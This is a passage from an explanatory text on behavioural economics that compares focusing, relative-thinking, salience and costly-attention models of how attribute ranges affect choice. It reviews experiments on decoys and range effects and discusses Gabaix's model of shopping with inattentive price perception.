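With ρ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, a range of 2 gets a weight of 0.67, a range of 3 gets 0.63 and a range of 5 gets 0.58. Suppose one option is better by 2 on one attribute and by 3 on another, while the other option is better by 5 on a third. Their true values are equal, but the perceived advantages are 3.2 and 2.9, so the decision-maker chooses the option with two smaller advantages. Under focusing, she would choose the option with the single large advantage.

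Relative thinking explains the attraction effect. The $700 decoy widens the price range from $100 to $200 and leaves the quality range at 20 points. The extra $100 for B now seems smaller, while its extra quality seems as large as before. With two attributes, the same argument works for any decoy that B dominates and A does not. Such a decoy costs at least as much as B, so it must have better quality than A, or A would dominate it too. Its quality is then within the existing range, so only the price range can grow.

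Some early studies seemed to rule out this explanation because moving the decoy further away, which widens the range, did little to increase the effect. Bushong and colleagues point to a 1995 meta-analysis and later experiments in which wider ranges did increase it.

In this theory, decoys have a limited effect on choice. No menu can make someone choose an option that another one dominates. With the sample function, the weight on an attribute never falls below 0.5, however wide its range. An advantage of 5 has a perceived value of at most 2.9, so it can't outweigh a disadvantage larger than 5.8, whatever else is on the menu. A firm with a better product can protect itself from a competitor's decoys by offering unattractive models of its own. If these make the ranges very wide, the competitor's decoys can't change the weights much.

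### Salience

Bordalo and colleagues compare each option with the average of the menu. An attribute is salient for an option when the option's level stands out from that average, and different attributes can be salient for different options. They assume two properties. Under ordering, an attribute becomes more salient as the option's level and the average move apart. Under diminishing sensitivity, it becomes less salient when both rise by the same amount, so a $10 difference stands out less among expensive goods. A function with both properties is

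σ = |a − ā| / (a + ā),

where a is the option's level and ā is the average. (This σ is unrelated to the standard deviation.)

If quality is more salient than price, the buyer multiplies quality by 2/(1 + δ) and price by 2δ/(1 + δ). If price is more salient, she swaps the two multipliers. Here δ (delta) is at most 1, and a buyer with δ = 1 is fully rational. With δ = 0.5, the multipliers are 4/3 and 2/3. Only their ratio affects her choices, so she chooses as if she gave the salient attribute full weight and the other attribute half weight.

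In their main example, someone chooses between a French syrah and an Australian shiraz. She values the syrah's quality at $30 and the shiraz's at $20. In a shop, the syrah costs $20 and the shiraz costs $10. A restaurant charges $40 more for each. In the last case below, the shop also sells a third wine that is as good as the syrah but costs $30. The perceived values assume a δ of 0.5.

| | Quality | Price | Salient attribute | True value | Perceived value |
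|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: syrah | 30 | 20 | Price | 10 | −6.7 |
| Shop: shiraz | 20 | 10 | Price | 10 | 0 |
| Restaurant: syrah | 30 | 60 | Quality | −30 | 0 |
| Restaurant: shiraz | 20 | 50 | Quality | −30 | −6.7 |
| Shop with decoy: syrah | 30 | 20 | Quality | 10 | 26.7 |
| Shop with decoy: shiraz | 20 | 10 | Price | 10 | 0 |
| Shop with decoy: third wine | 30 | 30 | Price | 0 | −20 |

In the shop, the average quality is 25 and the average price is 15. The syrah is 5 above average on both, but 5 is a larger share of 15, so its price stands out and she buys the shiraz. In the restaurant the average price is 55, a $5 deviation hardly shows, and she orders the syrah. In general, the higher quality or lower price of a wine stands out if the wine offers more quality per dollar than the average. (The example leaves out the option of ordering no wine, which would be best at these restaurant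 prices.)

The third wine raises the shop's average price to $20, which is what the syrah costs. The syrah's quality now stands out instead of its price, so she buys it. This is an attraction effect, and a decoy of the same quality produces it only if it costs between about $23 and $37.50. At $60, the third wine would raise the average price to $30 and make the syrah's low price its salient attribute. She would then go back to the shiraz, which is cheaper. Bushong and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and regard it as a weakness of the theory.

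Salience theory also predicts that decoys with little quality for their price help expensive, high-quality goods more than they help cheap ones. Bordalo and colleagues cite a survey of decoy studies that found this asymmetry.

None of the three theories fully explains the compromise effect. A third option with higher quality and a much higher price can make the middle one look like a good deal, as with the toasters. But when each extra dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of quality, all three options have the same true value, and a relative thinker is indifferent between them. In salience theory, the buyer usually chooses one of the extremes, because the ratio of quality to price is highest at one end.

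#### Expected and surprising prices

A buyer's memory of prices can also affect her choice, so Bordalo and colleagues extend the average to include the same goods at the prices she expected. If the restaurant's prices are as high as she expected, the result in the table holds. If both wines cost s dollars more than she expected, the average price rises by only half of s, because the expected prices stay in the average. Once s exceeds $15, the syrah's price becomes salient and she switches to the shiraz. Buyers become less sensitive to price differences when all prices rise as expected, but more sensitive when the rise is a large enough surprise.

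This extension could explain why, in a thought experiment by Richard Thaler, many people on a beach would pay more for a beer from a resort than for the same beer from a corner shop. Suppose the beer is worth $4 to someone with a δ of 0.5. In salience theory, the most she would pay equals the price she expects, as long as that price is between $2 and $8. She would therefore pay up to $3 at the shop and $7 at the resort if those are the prices she expects. Thaler's explanation was that people enjoy getting a good deal. The two explanations differ at extreme prices, because in salience theory she would pay at most $2 if she expected a price over $28.

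*Salience* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2021) reviews later versions of salience theory. The original theory ranks attributes by salience, so a tiny change in a price can reverse the ranking and make an option's perceived value jump. In a newer version, the weights change smoothly, and the buyer compares each option with similar goods she remembers instead of with the menu's average. A price that differs from those she remembers can therefore draw her attention even when every option in the shop costs the same. She may also fail to recall an attribute that isn't on display, such as maintenance costs, in which case she leaves it out of her calculation instead of assuming an average value.

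### Can a processing cost produce such effects?

Bordalo and colleagues classify salience as stimulus-driven attention, and the sparse max and rational inattention as goal-directed attention. But a processing cost can also make choices depend on the menu if the person judges an attribute's importance from the available options.

*Range Effects in Economic Choice* (Bondi, Csaba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between Los Angeles, which has much better weather, and Chicago, which is slightly better in many other ways. To use invented numbers, suppose city L beats city C by 10 on weather, and C beats L by 3 on each of four other attributes, such as schools and rents. C is better overall, by 12 to 10.

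Now apply the sparse max's linear penalty, with the range in place of importance:

m = max(0, 1 − κ/range²).

With κ at 9, weather gets a weight of 1 − 9/100 = 0.91. Each of the other attributes has a range of 3, so its weight is zero. The person perceives an advantage of 9.1 for L and none for C, so she picks L.

Then she learns of city D, which has the same weather as C and is 7 worse than C on each of the other four attributes. She would never move there, since both L and C dominate it. But the range of each of those four attributes is now 7, so the weight on each rises to 1 − 9/49 = 0.82.

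| | Weight on weather | Weight on each other attribute | Perceived advantages of L | Perceived advantages of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and C | 0.91 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 | L |
| L, C and D | 0.91 | 0.82 | 9.1 | 9.8 | C |

An option that nobody wants has changed the choice, and for the better.

#### What the cost does not explain

The illustration relies on the range more than the sparse max does. In Gabaix's main version, attention depends on an attribute's usual variation, so D matters only if it changes what variation she considers usual. His extension to shopping uses the standard deviation across the options on offer. If κ is 2.25, this measure gives the same weights as before when only L and C are available. But once D is available, the perceived advantages are 9.0 for L and 8.7 for C, so she still picks L. D would have to be 8 worse than C, instead of 7, to change her choice.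 The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the reversal of her choice.

Saving effort by itself also gives her no reason to respond to D. As long as she looks only at the weather, she picks L, so she won't end up in D. By attending to the other four attributes, she could gain 2 by moving to C instead of L, the same amount she could have gained before D appeared. If she knew all this, she would not change her attention weights. Similarly, in the directed cognition model that Gabaix and his colleagues tested, people inspect the options close to the lead, and D is not one of them. Attending to attributes with a wide range makes sense only as a rule of thumb, for someone who hasn't yet worked out which options are serious.

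She also has to know the range before she looks, much as the sparse max requires some prior knowledge. A glance may be enough to learn the range for a few cities on a map, but she could hardly learn the range of school quality without giving schools some attention.

If the attention cost makes people attend more to attributes with wide ranges, the model also predicts the opposite of the attraction effect when there are only two attributes. The $700 washing machine widens the price range but not the quality range, so under the penalty formula only price gets more attention, which favours the cheap machine. City D could help C only because it widened the ranges of the attributes on which C was better than L. An ordinary decoy, like the $700 machine, widens the range of the attribute on which its neighbour is worse.

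So normalization needs a different source, possibly a limit on precision. Suppose a person can distinguish only eleven evenly spaced levels on an attribute and spreads them over its range. When the range is 10, the levels are 1 apart, and she easily notices a difference of 3. When the range is 70, they are 7 apart, and she may not notice it. Bushong and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Alireza Soltani, Benedetto De Martino and Colin Camerer that derives range effects from the biophysical limits of neurons. This explanation also relies on limited mental capacity, but it doesn't assume that each attribute takes effort to consider, and the person may misjudge an attribute even while attending fully to it.

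The theories therefore combine two separate ideas. A processing cost can explain why someone drops minor attributes altogether. How large a difference looks once she attends to it depends instead on assumptions about perception, such as normalization and diminishing sensitivity.

Raising the stakes could help distinguish a processing cost from focusing. If every difference between L and C tripled and κ stayed at 9, the perceived advantages would be 29.7 for L and 32 for C, and the person would correctly choose C even without D. If her focus weights were instead the square root of the range, she would pick L at any scale, because the weights would grow in the same proportion. As Kőszegi and Szeidl point out, higher stakes lead to better decisions in theories with an attention cost but can make the bias worse in theirs. The test doesn't work if κ rises with the importance of the problem, as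 in Gabaix's proportional version, or if the focus weights level off at high stakes.

### Where the theories disagree

The table compares the theories on three changes, with price and quality as the only attributes. In the second column, the better-quality option dominates the decoy, but the cheaper option does not.

| | One large advantage against several small ones | Adding a decoy | Adding the same amount to every price |
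|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing | Favours the large one | Hurts the option that dominates it | No effect |
| Relative thinking | Favours the small ones | Helps the option that dominates it | No effect |
| Salience | Depends on the averages | Helps or hurts, depending on the decoy's price | Less weight on price if expected, more after a large surprise |
| Linear penalty, using the range | Favours the large one | Hurts the option that dominates it | No effect |

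In salience theory, a large advantage attracts buyers only if the product has no glaring weakness. Bordalo and colleagues give the example that buyers may value a car more for an unusually spacious back seat, but not if it also has an extremely small trunk. They think focusing theory puts too much weight on concentrated advantages, since makers of high-quality goods try to avoid any shortcomings.

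Bushong and colleagues compare the theories with an example of three jobs.

| | Salary | Days off |
|---|---|---|
| Job X | $100,000 | 199 |
| Job Y | $110,000 | 189 |
| Job Z | $120,000 | 119 |

A day off is worth $1,000 to the worker, so X and Y are equally good and Z is much worse. Adding Z doubles the salary range but makes the range of days off eight times as wide. Under relative thinking, the worker then cares less about days off and takes Y, whereas under focusing she cares more about them and takes X.

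Salience theory predicts that she prefers Y when only X and Y are available, because the salaries differ more in proportion to their average than the days off do. Once Z is available, days off stand out and she takes X. But if she doesn't count weekends, X and Y offer 95 and 85 days of vacation. The ten-day difference is now larger in proportion to the average, so the theory predicts that she prefers X even without Z. Its predictions depend on whether she counts weekends as days off, while those of the two theories based on the range do not.

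Those two theories have a similar weakness, because their predictions depend on which options the decision-maker considers. The restaurant's $40 markup doesn't change the range of prices between the syrah and the shiraz. But if the diner also considers buying no wine, at a price of zero, the price range is $20 in the shop and $60 in the restaurant. A relative thinker then finds the extra $10 for the syrah less important in the restaurant, as in salience theory, whereas someone who focuses on wide ranges finds it more important.

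Relative thinking also has to include the option of not buying to explain a result by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. People are more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one. If they can also buy nothing, the range of spending is the full price, and $5 looks smaller next to $125 than next to $15.

Bushong and colleagues admit that theories of this kind barely specify which options people compare. A car buyer could buy two cars, but no one counts that option in the range. Kőszegi and Szeidl let people disregard clearly inferior options, and suggest that a fuller theory might exclude all dominated options. City D and the $700 washing machine would then have no effect on focus.

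The theories' predictions also depend on what people treat as one attribute. Suppose someone is just willing to pay $17,000 for a car and, if she buys it, just willing to pay another $500 for a radio. The dealer offers the two together for $17,500. If she treats the car and radio as one attribute, she is indifferent. If she treats them as separate attributes, relative thinking predicts that she strictly prefers to buy, because two separate advantages count for more. Focusing predicts that she strictly prefers not to, because one large payment outweighs two smaller benefits. A single offer could show both how she divides up the purchase and which way an attribute's range affects the weight she gives it.

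### Simple and complex choices

Contrast and normalization can operate together. Bushong and colleagues suggest that contrast determines how much attention an attribute gets, while normalization determines how large a difference on that attribute looks. They conjecture that normalization dominates in simple choices and contrast in complex ones. Someone weighing price against quality already has both in mind, so a wider range of prices only makes a given price difference look smaller. When there are ten attributes to consider, a person may notice only those on which the options differ most.

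The conjecture would explain why both theories seem convincing. Almost all of Bushong and colleagues' examples have three attributes or fewer, while most of Kőszegi and Szeidl's have many. The support for each theory may come from the choices that suit it.

Bushong and colleagues sketch a combined model in which each attribute's weight is γ × w(Δ). Here γ (gamma) is a focus weight that depends only on the rank of the attribute's range, and w(Δ) is the weight from relative thinking. In their example, the attribute with the widest range gets half of the total focus, the next gets half of what remains, and so on, until the last two share the rest equally. Attributes with equal ranges also share equally. With two attributes, each gets half, so only relative thinking affects the choice. With ranges of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the first attribute gets 1/2 and the others get 1/8 each.

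They call this formulation crude, and they chose the equal split for two attributes so that relative thinking would determine such choices. The model therefore expresses the conjecture but doesn't explain it. It also isn't obvious that the number of attributes makes a choice complex, since a choice with six attributes can be easier than one with two hard-to-compare attributes if one option is better on nearly all six. Bondi and colleagues have since tested the conjecture by varying the number of attributes.

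The combined model gives a different result from the penalty formula in the city example. With L and C alone, weather has the widest range and gets half of the focus, while the other four attributes get an eighth each. Using the sample function for w, the perceived advantages are 2.7 for L and 0.94 for C, so the person picks L. Adding D widens the range of the four attributes from 3 to 7, but weather still has the widest range, so the focus weights don't change. D only lowers C's perceived advantage to 0.84, which makes her slightly more inclined to choose L. If D were 11 worse than C on each of the four attributes, their ranges would be wider than weather's and they would get almost a quarter of the focus each. The perceived advantages would then be 0.3 for L and 1.5 for C, and she would pick C.

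## Experiments on attribute ranges and complexity

Experimenters test whether a wider range gives an attribute more weight or less by keeping two options fixed and changing the rest of the menu. Suppose one washing machine is cheaper and another is quieter. If a wider range of prices leads more people to choose the cheaper one, price has gained weight, as focusing predicts. Relative thinking predicts that price will lose weight, so more people will choose the quieter one. Experiments with real payments have produced both results.

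### Evidence for contrast

In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström (2016) asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to choose between streams of payments. They recruited 602 participants and analysed the choices of the 500 who answered a comprehension question. One stream paid about $1.63 today, $0.88 in a week and $0.50 in two weeks. The other paid $1.25 today, $0.50 in two weeks and an amount in a week that rose from $1.00 to $1.88 over eight choices. The amount at which a participant switched to the second stream showed roughly where she was indifferent between the two.

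Andersson and colleagues then added a third stream, which participants picked less than 4 percent of the time. When it widened the range of today's payments, the stream that paid more today gained 6.2 percentage points compared with control menus, as focusing predicts. When it widened the range of the one-week payments, the stream that paid more in a week gained only 2.9 points, which could be chance. The choices were noisy because everyone was close to indifferent. Even on the control menus, participants stuck to their earlier preference only about 45 to 69 percent of the time.

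In two further tasks, the third stream widened the range of the payment on which one stream was better, but it was also an ordinary decoy for the other stream, so focusing and the attraction effect predicted opposite choices. In one task, choices shifted by about 5 points in the direction focusing predicts. Neither effect was detectable in the other task.

In the published version, Andersson and colleagues (2021) report that the focusing effect shrinks when participants see numbers instead of graphs or have to wait before answering. Participants in the original experiment took only seven seconds per choice on average, so a quick visual impression may account for much of the effect.

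Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*, tested a different prediction of focusing, the bias towards concentrated advantages. Participants chose between work plans for eight days, each rewarded with a restaurant voucher valid on a single later day. In some choices, they could do extra tasks on one workday for a slightly more valuable voucher. In others, they could do extra tasks on all eight days for a much more valuable one. Someone who only discounts the future should accept the same number of extra tasks per day in both cases. Under focusing, the single large reward outweighs the eight small amounts of extra work, and she accepts too many tasks in the eight-day case.

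Participants accepted 23 percent more tasks per day than their one-day choices implied. In a control group without the concentrated reward, participants accepted 2 percent fewer, which makes the effect 25 percent. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues (2021) report an effect of 22.4 percent in the published version. *Replication Report* confirms the five main findings, but it only repeats the analysis on the original data, so it does not show that new participants would behave the same way.

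The size of the effect depended heavily on the display. For two other groups, the researchers wrote the voucher increase as a long sum (€7.50 + €2.90 + €2.70 and so on) instead of €31.10, and stated the number of extra tasks per day directly. The effect fell to 9 percent, although the dates and amounts were the same and focusing theory predicts no change. More than half of the original effect therefore seems to come from how easily people could take in the totals. But the new display made the work easier to grasp and the reward harder to grasp, so the remaining bias might not be 9 percent if both were easy.

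### Evidence for normalization

Bushong and colleagues ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 492 people answered hypothetical questions. They imagined that they had spent 30 minutes in a shop and were about to buy a phone for $500 when the clerk offered them $5 off for completing a 15-minute survey. Of those who had expected to pay between $490 and $510, 58 percent would do the survey, compared with 44 percent of those who had expected to pay between $190 and $810. The first group also had a wide range of expected visit lengths, while the second had a narrow range. A $5 discount seems to matter less to people when they expect a wider range of prices.

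In the second experiment, which used real work, 570 participants practiced counting symbols in images and then ranked four contracts for doing it. Everyone saw contract B, which paid $2.20 for 14 images, and contract C, which paid $2.80 for 18. For one group, the other two contracts widened the range of pay, with $4.50 for 14 images and $0.50 for 18. For the other group, they widened the range of work, with $2.80 for 2 images and $2.20 for 30. In each menu, one of the added contracts was obviously the best and the other obviously the worst, so the researchers looked at how people ranked B and C.

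With the wide range of work, 46.3 percent of participants preferred C, the better-paid contract, compared with 35.5 percent with the wide range of pay (p = 0.009). The extra $0.60 seems to have counted for less next to a difference of $4, as relative thinking predicts. The design isolates the effect of the range unusually well because average pay and average work are the same in both menus, so salience theory predicts no difference. Each added contract is also either better than both B and C or worse than both, so it doesn't act as a decoy for just one of them.

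Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, studied shopping decisions about products that came in a better and a more basic version, such as 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, or a Bose speaker and one from Amazon's own brand. Participants first stated the most they would pay for each version, then saw both versions at various prices and could buy one or neither. About one in five won an $80 bonus and might then have one of their decisions carried out.

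Suppose a participant values the large box of truffles at $60 and the small one at $30. If the large box costs $70, she won't buy it, so raising its price to $120 should make no difference. But because she can also buy nothing and pay $0, the increase widens the range of prices from $70 to $120. Under focusing, price gets more weight and the small box becomes less attractive, whereas under relative thinking, price gets less weight. For example, if each attribute's weight is proportional to its range to the power of −0.2, the most she would pay for the small box rises from about $31 to $34.50. She would then buy it at $33, which she would have refused before.

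Somerville proves that in such cases only relative thinking allows a price rise to increase the chance that people buy something, and he found such an increase. He estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17 percent more. However, raising one price also raises the average price, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the range as well as the work contracts do.

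An attribute's range is probably not the only thing that affects its weight. *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect* (Daviet and Webb, 2019) reports an experiment on the attraction effect in which a second decoy was placed inside the existing range. Adding it reduced the relative popularity of the option that the first decoy was meant to help. A theory that weights attributes only by their range predicts no change in the relative popularity of the main options.

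### Two attributes and four

These results partly fit Bushong and colleagues' conjecture that normalization dominates simple choices and contrast dominates complex ones. Normalization dominated in choices with two attributes, and contrast dominated in the work plans, which involved costs and rewards on nine days. But contrast also dominated in Andersson and colleagues' main payment streams, which differed on only two dates. The studies also differ in rewards, displays and participants, so comparing them can't establish whether complexity determines which effect dominates.

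Bondi and colleagues therefore varied the number of attributes within one experiment. They recruited 1,603 people on Prolific, another online platform, and randomly assigned each person one of four menus. The two-attribute menus closely followed the earlier work contracts. The four-attribute menus added two more kinds of work: translating seven-digit numbers into letters, and waiting at the screen to click a button whenever it appeared.

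| Menu | Contract | Wage | Images to count | Numbers to translate | Minutes of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | B | £2.20 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Both | C | £2.70 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Wide money | A | £4.80 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Wide money | D | £0.10 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Wide effort | A | £2.70 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Wide effort | D | £2.20 | 20 | 11 | 6 |

The two-attribute contracts have only the wage and the counting task. The wide-money menu has a wage range of £4.70 and a counting range of 3 images, while the wide-effort menu has ranges of £0.50 and 19 images. The ranges for translating and waiting are the same in both. Participants ranked the four contracts, and one in ten then had to do some of the work. The computer drew two contracts at random for each of these people and assigned the one they had ranked higher, so participants had good reason to rank honestly.

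C pays more than B, but B requires less counting. Someone who chooses B on the wide-money menu and C on the wide-effort menu gives each attribute less weight when its range is wide, so she must be a relative thinker. Someone who chooses C on the wide-money menu and B on the wide-effort menu gives each attribute more weight when its range is wide, so she must be a focuser. If she ranks B and C the same way on both menus, we can't tell from her choices which theory describes her, because she may like one contract so much that no change in the weights would alter her ranking.

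The researchers showed each person only one menu, because seeing one menu might have influenced how she saw another. They could therefore observe the share of each group that preferred B, but not individual reversals. The wide-effort share minus the wide-money share equals the share of people who would reverse as focusers minus the share who would reverse as relative thinkers. A difference of one percentage point could mean that hardly anyone responds to ranges, or that 20 percent reverse in one direction and 19 percent in the other.

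| | Prefer B, wide effort | Prefer B, wide money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 48.1% | 47.3% | 0.9 points (p = 0.80) |
| Four attributes | 43.4% | 30.5% | 12.9 points (p < 0.001) |
| Two attributes, time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% | 9.5 points (p = 0.01) |

The range had no detectable effect with two attributes but produced a clear contrast effect with four. The increase of 12.0 points between the two cases is also statistically significant (p = 0.01), though its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 22 points. The experiment therefore supports the part of the conjecture about complex choices, but it offers no evidence that normalization dominates in simple ones.

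Adding the two tasks reduced the share preferring B by 17 points on the wide-money menu and by 5 on the wide-effort menu. If people had merely started focusing on the attribute with the widest range, B should have gained on the wide-effort menu. The extra tasks may have made C more attractive in general, since it involves less waiting. Bondi and colleagues had tested the two-attribute versions of B and C on 300 people to make sure about half preferred each, but they did not do this for the four-attribute versions. A general shift towards C would affect both menus, though, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

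The third row comes from a follow-up that Bondi and colleagues designed after seeing the first results. They gave about 800 new participants the two-attribute menus and offered a £0.50 bonus for submitting the ranking within 30 seconds, paid only if they were chosen to do the work. The pressure was mild, since the median participant had taken 35 seconds without a deadline, and 66 percent met it. A contrast effect still appeared. The evidence that the deadline caused it is weaker, because the difference from the untimed case is 8.6 points with a p-value of 0.08. The timed participants also took part later, so the deadline was not randomly assigned.

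Bondi and colleagues get stronger results when they include only people who ranked the obviously best contract first and the obviously worst one last, which they suggest removes careless answers. The contrast effect is then 16.4 points with four attributes and 14.7 under time pressure, and the effect of the deadline becomes significant (p = 0.01). But the menu affected who passed this check: 78 to 82 percent passed when the effort range was wide, compared with 84 to 91 percent when the money range was wide. The remaining groups may therefore differ in more than the menu they saw, so the results for all participants are more trustworthy.

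### The missing normalization effect

The two-attribute result does not match the one it was meant to reproduce. Bushong and colleagues found an effect of 10.8 points toward normalization, while Bondi and colleagues found 0.9 points toward contrast. The gap of nearly 12 points has a standard error of 5.4, which implies a p-value of about 0.03, although a footnote in the paper lists it as 0.068. The precision-weighted average of the two estimates is about 4 points toward normalization, with a margin of error of about 5, so a small normalization effect in such choices is still possible.

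Bondi and colleagues discuss several possible reasons for the gap. They used fewer and smaller images so that the four-attribute contracts would not take too long. Contract B required checking 2,100 symbols in the original experiment but only 936 in theirs, for similar pay. As a result, work may have mattered less to their participants. The range of work was also wider in the original experiment, at 28 images instead of 19. They think differences in currency and inflation are unlikely to matter much.

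The participants may also have differed. Those on Mechanical Turk took a median of 19 seconds to rank the contracts, compared with 35 on Prolific, perhaps because their time was more valuable to them. Haste is a poor explanation for the gap in results, though, because it would have to produce normalization, and the deadline pushed the Prolific participants towards contrast instead. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since almost the same share of people in both experiments (88 and 87 percent) put the best contract first and the worst last. Bondi and colleagues are left with the possibility that the original sample contained more people inclined to relative thinking, which could be true but gives no way to predict which effect the next sample will show.

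### A combined weight

To fit both effects into one framework, Bondi and colleagues write the weight on an attribute with range Δ as

w(Δ) = f(Δ) × r(Δ),

where f is a focusing weight that rises with the range and r is a relative-thinking weight that falls with it. Both can depend on the number of attributes and on cognitive load, meaning how heavily the situation taxes a person's thinking.

Suppose that widening a range halves r. If it also doubles f when there are two attributes, the effects cancel and the weight stays the same. If it triples f when there are four, the weight rises by half. Simple choices could therefore show no range effect because two strong effects cancel. In the original work-contract experiment, r would have had to fall by more than f rose.

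The framework is more flexible than the sketch by Bushong and colleagues, because it allows for the contrast that appeared in two-attribute choices under time pressure. This flexibility also means that the framework explains little. The results show only that w rises more steeply with the range when there are more attributes or less time, which could happen because focusing grows stronger or because relative thinking grows weaker. Bondi and colleagues conclude that focusing grows stronger, but they have to assume that r does not depend on the number of attributes and that time pressure doesn't weaken either bias. They call the framework a stopgap until someone derives these weights from an underlying process.

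### Costly attention as an explanation

A processing cost is one candidate for that process, and it predicts the time-pressure result. Under the linear penalty from the sparse max, with range in place of importance, two attributes with ranges of 10 and 5 have weights of 0.91 and 0.64 when the attention cost κ is 9. If a deadline raises κ to 20, the weights fall to 0.80 and 0.20. The attribute with the wider range then has four times as much weight as the other, up from 1.4 times.

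The four-attribute result is harder to explain in this way. With a fixed κ, the buyer in the sparse max chooses each weight separately, so having to translate numbers as well would not change the weight she gives to wages or counting. A limit shared across attributes, such as a fixed budget of attention, could explain the result. So could Gabaix's proportional version, in which κ grows with the total importance of all attributes. Bondi and colleagues also suggest that with more attributes, finding the ones with the widest ranges takes more effort, which leaves less for inspecting the others.

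They believe costly attention explains their results best, because people who could process attributes without effort would presumably consider all of them and might weight them equally. They also accept that a wide range may simply stand out. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it recorded rankings and response times but not what people looked at. A participant who prefers C on the wide-money menu may have skipped the counting column, or she may have read every number and been more impressed by the gap between £0.10 and £4.80.

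Participants took 44.3 seconds on average to rank contracts with two attributes and 49.6 seconds with four. The four-attribute table contains 16 numbers instead of 8, so the average time per number fell from 5.5 to 3.1 seconds. Participants therefore gave each number less attention on average, but they may have read all of them faster instead of skipping some.

An experiment could test this more directly by hiding the numbers in boxes that open under the mouse, as Payne and colleagues did with gambles. If attention takes effort and people use it selectively, they should open fewer boxes for attributes with narrow ranges, and a deadline should strengthen this effect. If a wide range only changes how large a difference feels, changing the range should affect people's choices but not how many boxes they open.

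## What choices reveal about ignored attributes

Outside the laboratory, economists usually see only what people buy, so a weak response to an attribute could mean either that buyers partly ignored it or that they cared little about it. The buyer who paid $500 for washing machine A instead of $560 for B had an attention weight of 0.4, so she valued B's $100 saving on electricity at only $40. A tenant who reads every label but whose landlord pays 60 percent of the electricity bill would also value the saving at $40 and buy A. The two will make the same choice between the machines at any prices and running costs, because their choices depend only on w × m, where w is how much a person cares about an attribute and m is how much of it enters the decision.

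The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. If a new efficiency standard removed machine A from the shops, the inattentive buyer would be $40 better off and the tenant $20 worse off. Economists call a quantity identified if enough data of a given kind would determine it. Purchases identify the product w × m, but to separate w from m, economists need either an assumption about how fully attentive people behave or more control over what people see.

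### Shopping with misperceived prices

Consumer theory contains a strong assumption of this kind. Gabaix derives it by applying attention weights to a shopper who divides a budget between several goods. Each price has its own weight and default value. The first difficulty is that a shopper who underestimates prices will plan to spend more than she has.

A fully attentive shopper buys goods in amounts that make the ratio of their marginal utilities (the benefit of a little more of each good) equal the ratio of their prices. Gabaix keeps this rule but replaces the actual prices with the ones the shopper perceives. She then scales her planned spending up or down until her basket costs exactly what she has. He compares this to a cashier who tells her she is $1 over, waits while she takes something out, and adds up the basket again.

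Suppose a shopper has $3 to spend on c₁ kilos of apples and c₂ kilos of pears, and her utility is ln c₁ + ln c₂. Apples cost $1 a kilo and pears cost $2, but she thinks pears cost $1 too, so she wants equal amounts. She puts 1.5 kilos of each in her basket. At the till this comes to $4.50, so she puts fruit back until she has one kilo of each. A fully attentive shopper would buy 1.5 kilos of apples and 0.75 kilos of pears. The mistake costs her only about $0.17, since an attentive shopper could reach the same utility with $2.83.

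The result depends heavily on how she deals with the overspending. Gabaix considers a different rule, in which she buys what she planned of every good except the last and spends whatever is left on that one. If pears come last, she buys 1.5 kilos of apples and has $1.50 left for 0.75 kilos of pears, which is the best possible basket. If apples come last, she spends all $3 on pears and gets no apples. Gabaix thinks this rule makes sense when there is a natural last item, such as savings, but not for apples and pears. She could also cut everything by the same percentage, but that could leave a shopper without enough of a good she can't live without. Under Gabaix's own rule, she cuts luxuries more than necessities. He defends his rule as plausible and mathematically convenient, and offers no data on how shoppers stay within their budgets.

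### Nominal illusion and asymmetric substitution

If pears also cost $1, her default is correct and she buys 1.5 kilos of each fruit. Then both prices and her budget rise by 10 percent. A fully attentive shopper would buy the same amounts, because she can afford exactly the same baskets as before. But this shopper notices only the price of apples, so apples seem more expensive than pears, and she buys 1.43 kilos of apples and 1.57 of pears. This is nominal illusion again, in purchases instead of wage forecasts. It is a useful clue to inattention because no taste for fruit could produce it.

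Her choices reveal only differences in attention, however. If she gave both prices a weight of 0.5, both would seem to rise by 5 percent and she would keep buying equal amounts.

Economists can learn more by looking at one price at a time. If the price of pears rises slightly and the shopper gets just enough extra money to afford her old basket, any change in her purchases comes from substituting between goods, not from being poorer. The Slutsky matrix is a table of these changes, with a row for each good and a column for each price. For a fully attentive shopper, the table is symmetric, meaning that a one-cent rise in the price of pears changes her purchases of apples by exactly as much as a one-cent rise in the price of apples changes her purchases of pears. Gabaix quotes several textbook authors who find this symmetry hard to explain intuitively.

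Inattention breaks the symmetry. If her attention weight on the price of pears is 0.4, the whole column for that price shrinks to 0.4 of its size. In general, at the default prices,

observed response of good i to price j = mⱼ × fully attentive response.

The table gives the responses in kilos per dollar, starting from 1.5 kilos of each fruit at $1.

| | Price of apples, full attention | Price of pears, full attention | Price of pears, weight 0.4 |
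|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | −0.75 | +0.75 | +0.30 |
| Pears | +0.75 | −0.75 | −0.30 |

The same numbers also imply nominal illusion. When both prices rise together, the attentive shopper's two reactions cancel out, but the inattentive shopper's reactions of −0.75 and +0.30 do not, so the inattentive shopper buys fewer apples.

An economist who observed the responses of +0.30 and +0.75 could divide the first by the second and conclude that pears get 0.4 times as much attention as apples. But the weights themselves would remain unknown, because they could be 1 for apples and 0.4 for pears, or 0.5 and 0.2 for someone twice as willing to substitute. Gabaix notes that changes in the default prices would reveal the weights, but defaults are in people's heads and are hard to observe.

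With only two goods, some pair of weights can explain any asymmetry in which both responses have the same sign. A third good makes it possible to test that explanation. If pears get 0.4 times as much attention as apples, and plums get half as much as pears, then plums must get 0.2 times as much as apples. If the ratio in the data is different, something other than these attention weights is causing the asymmetry.

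### Which insurance plans people consider

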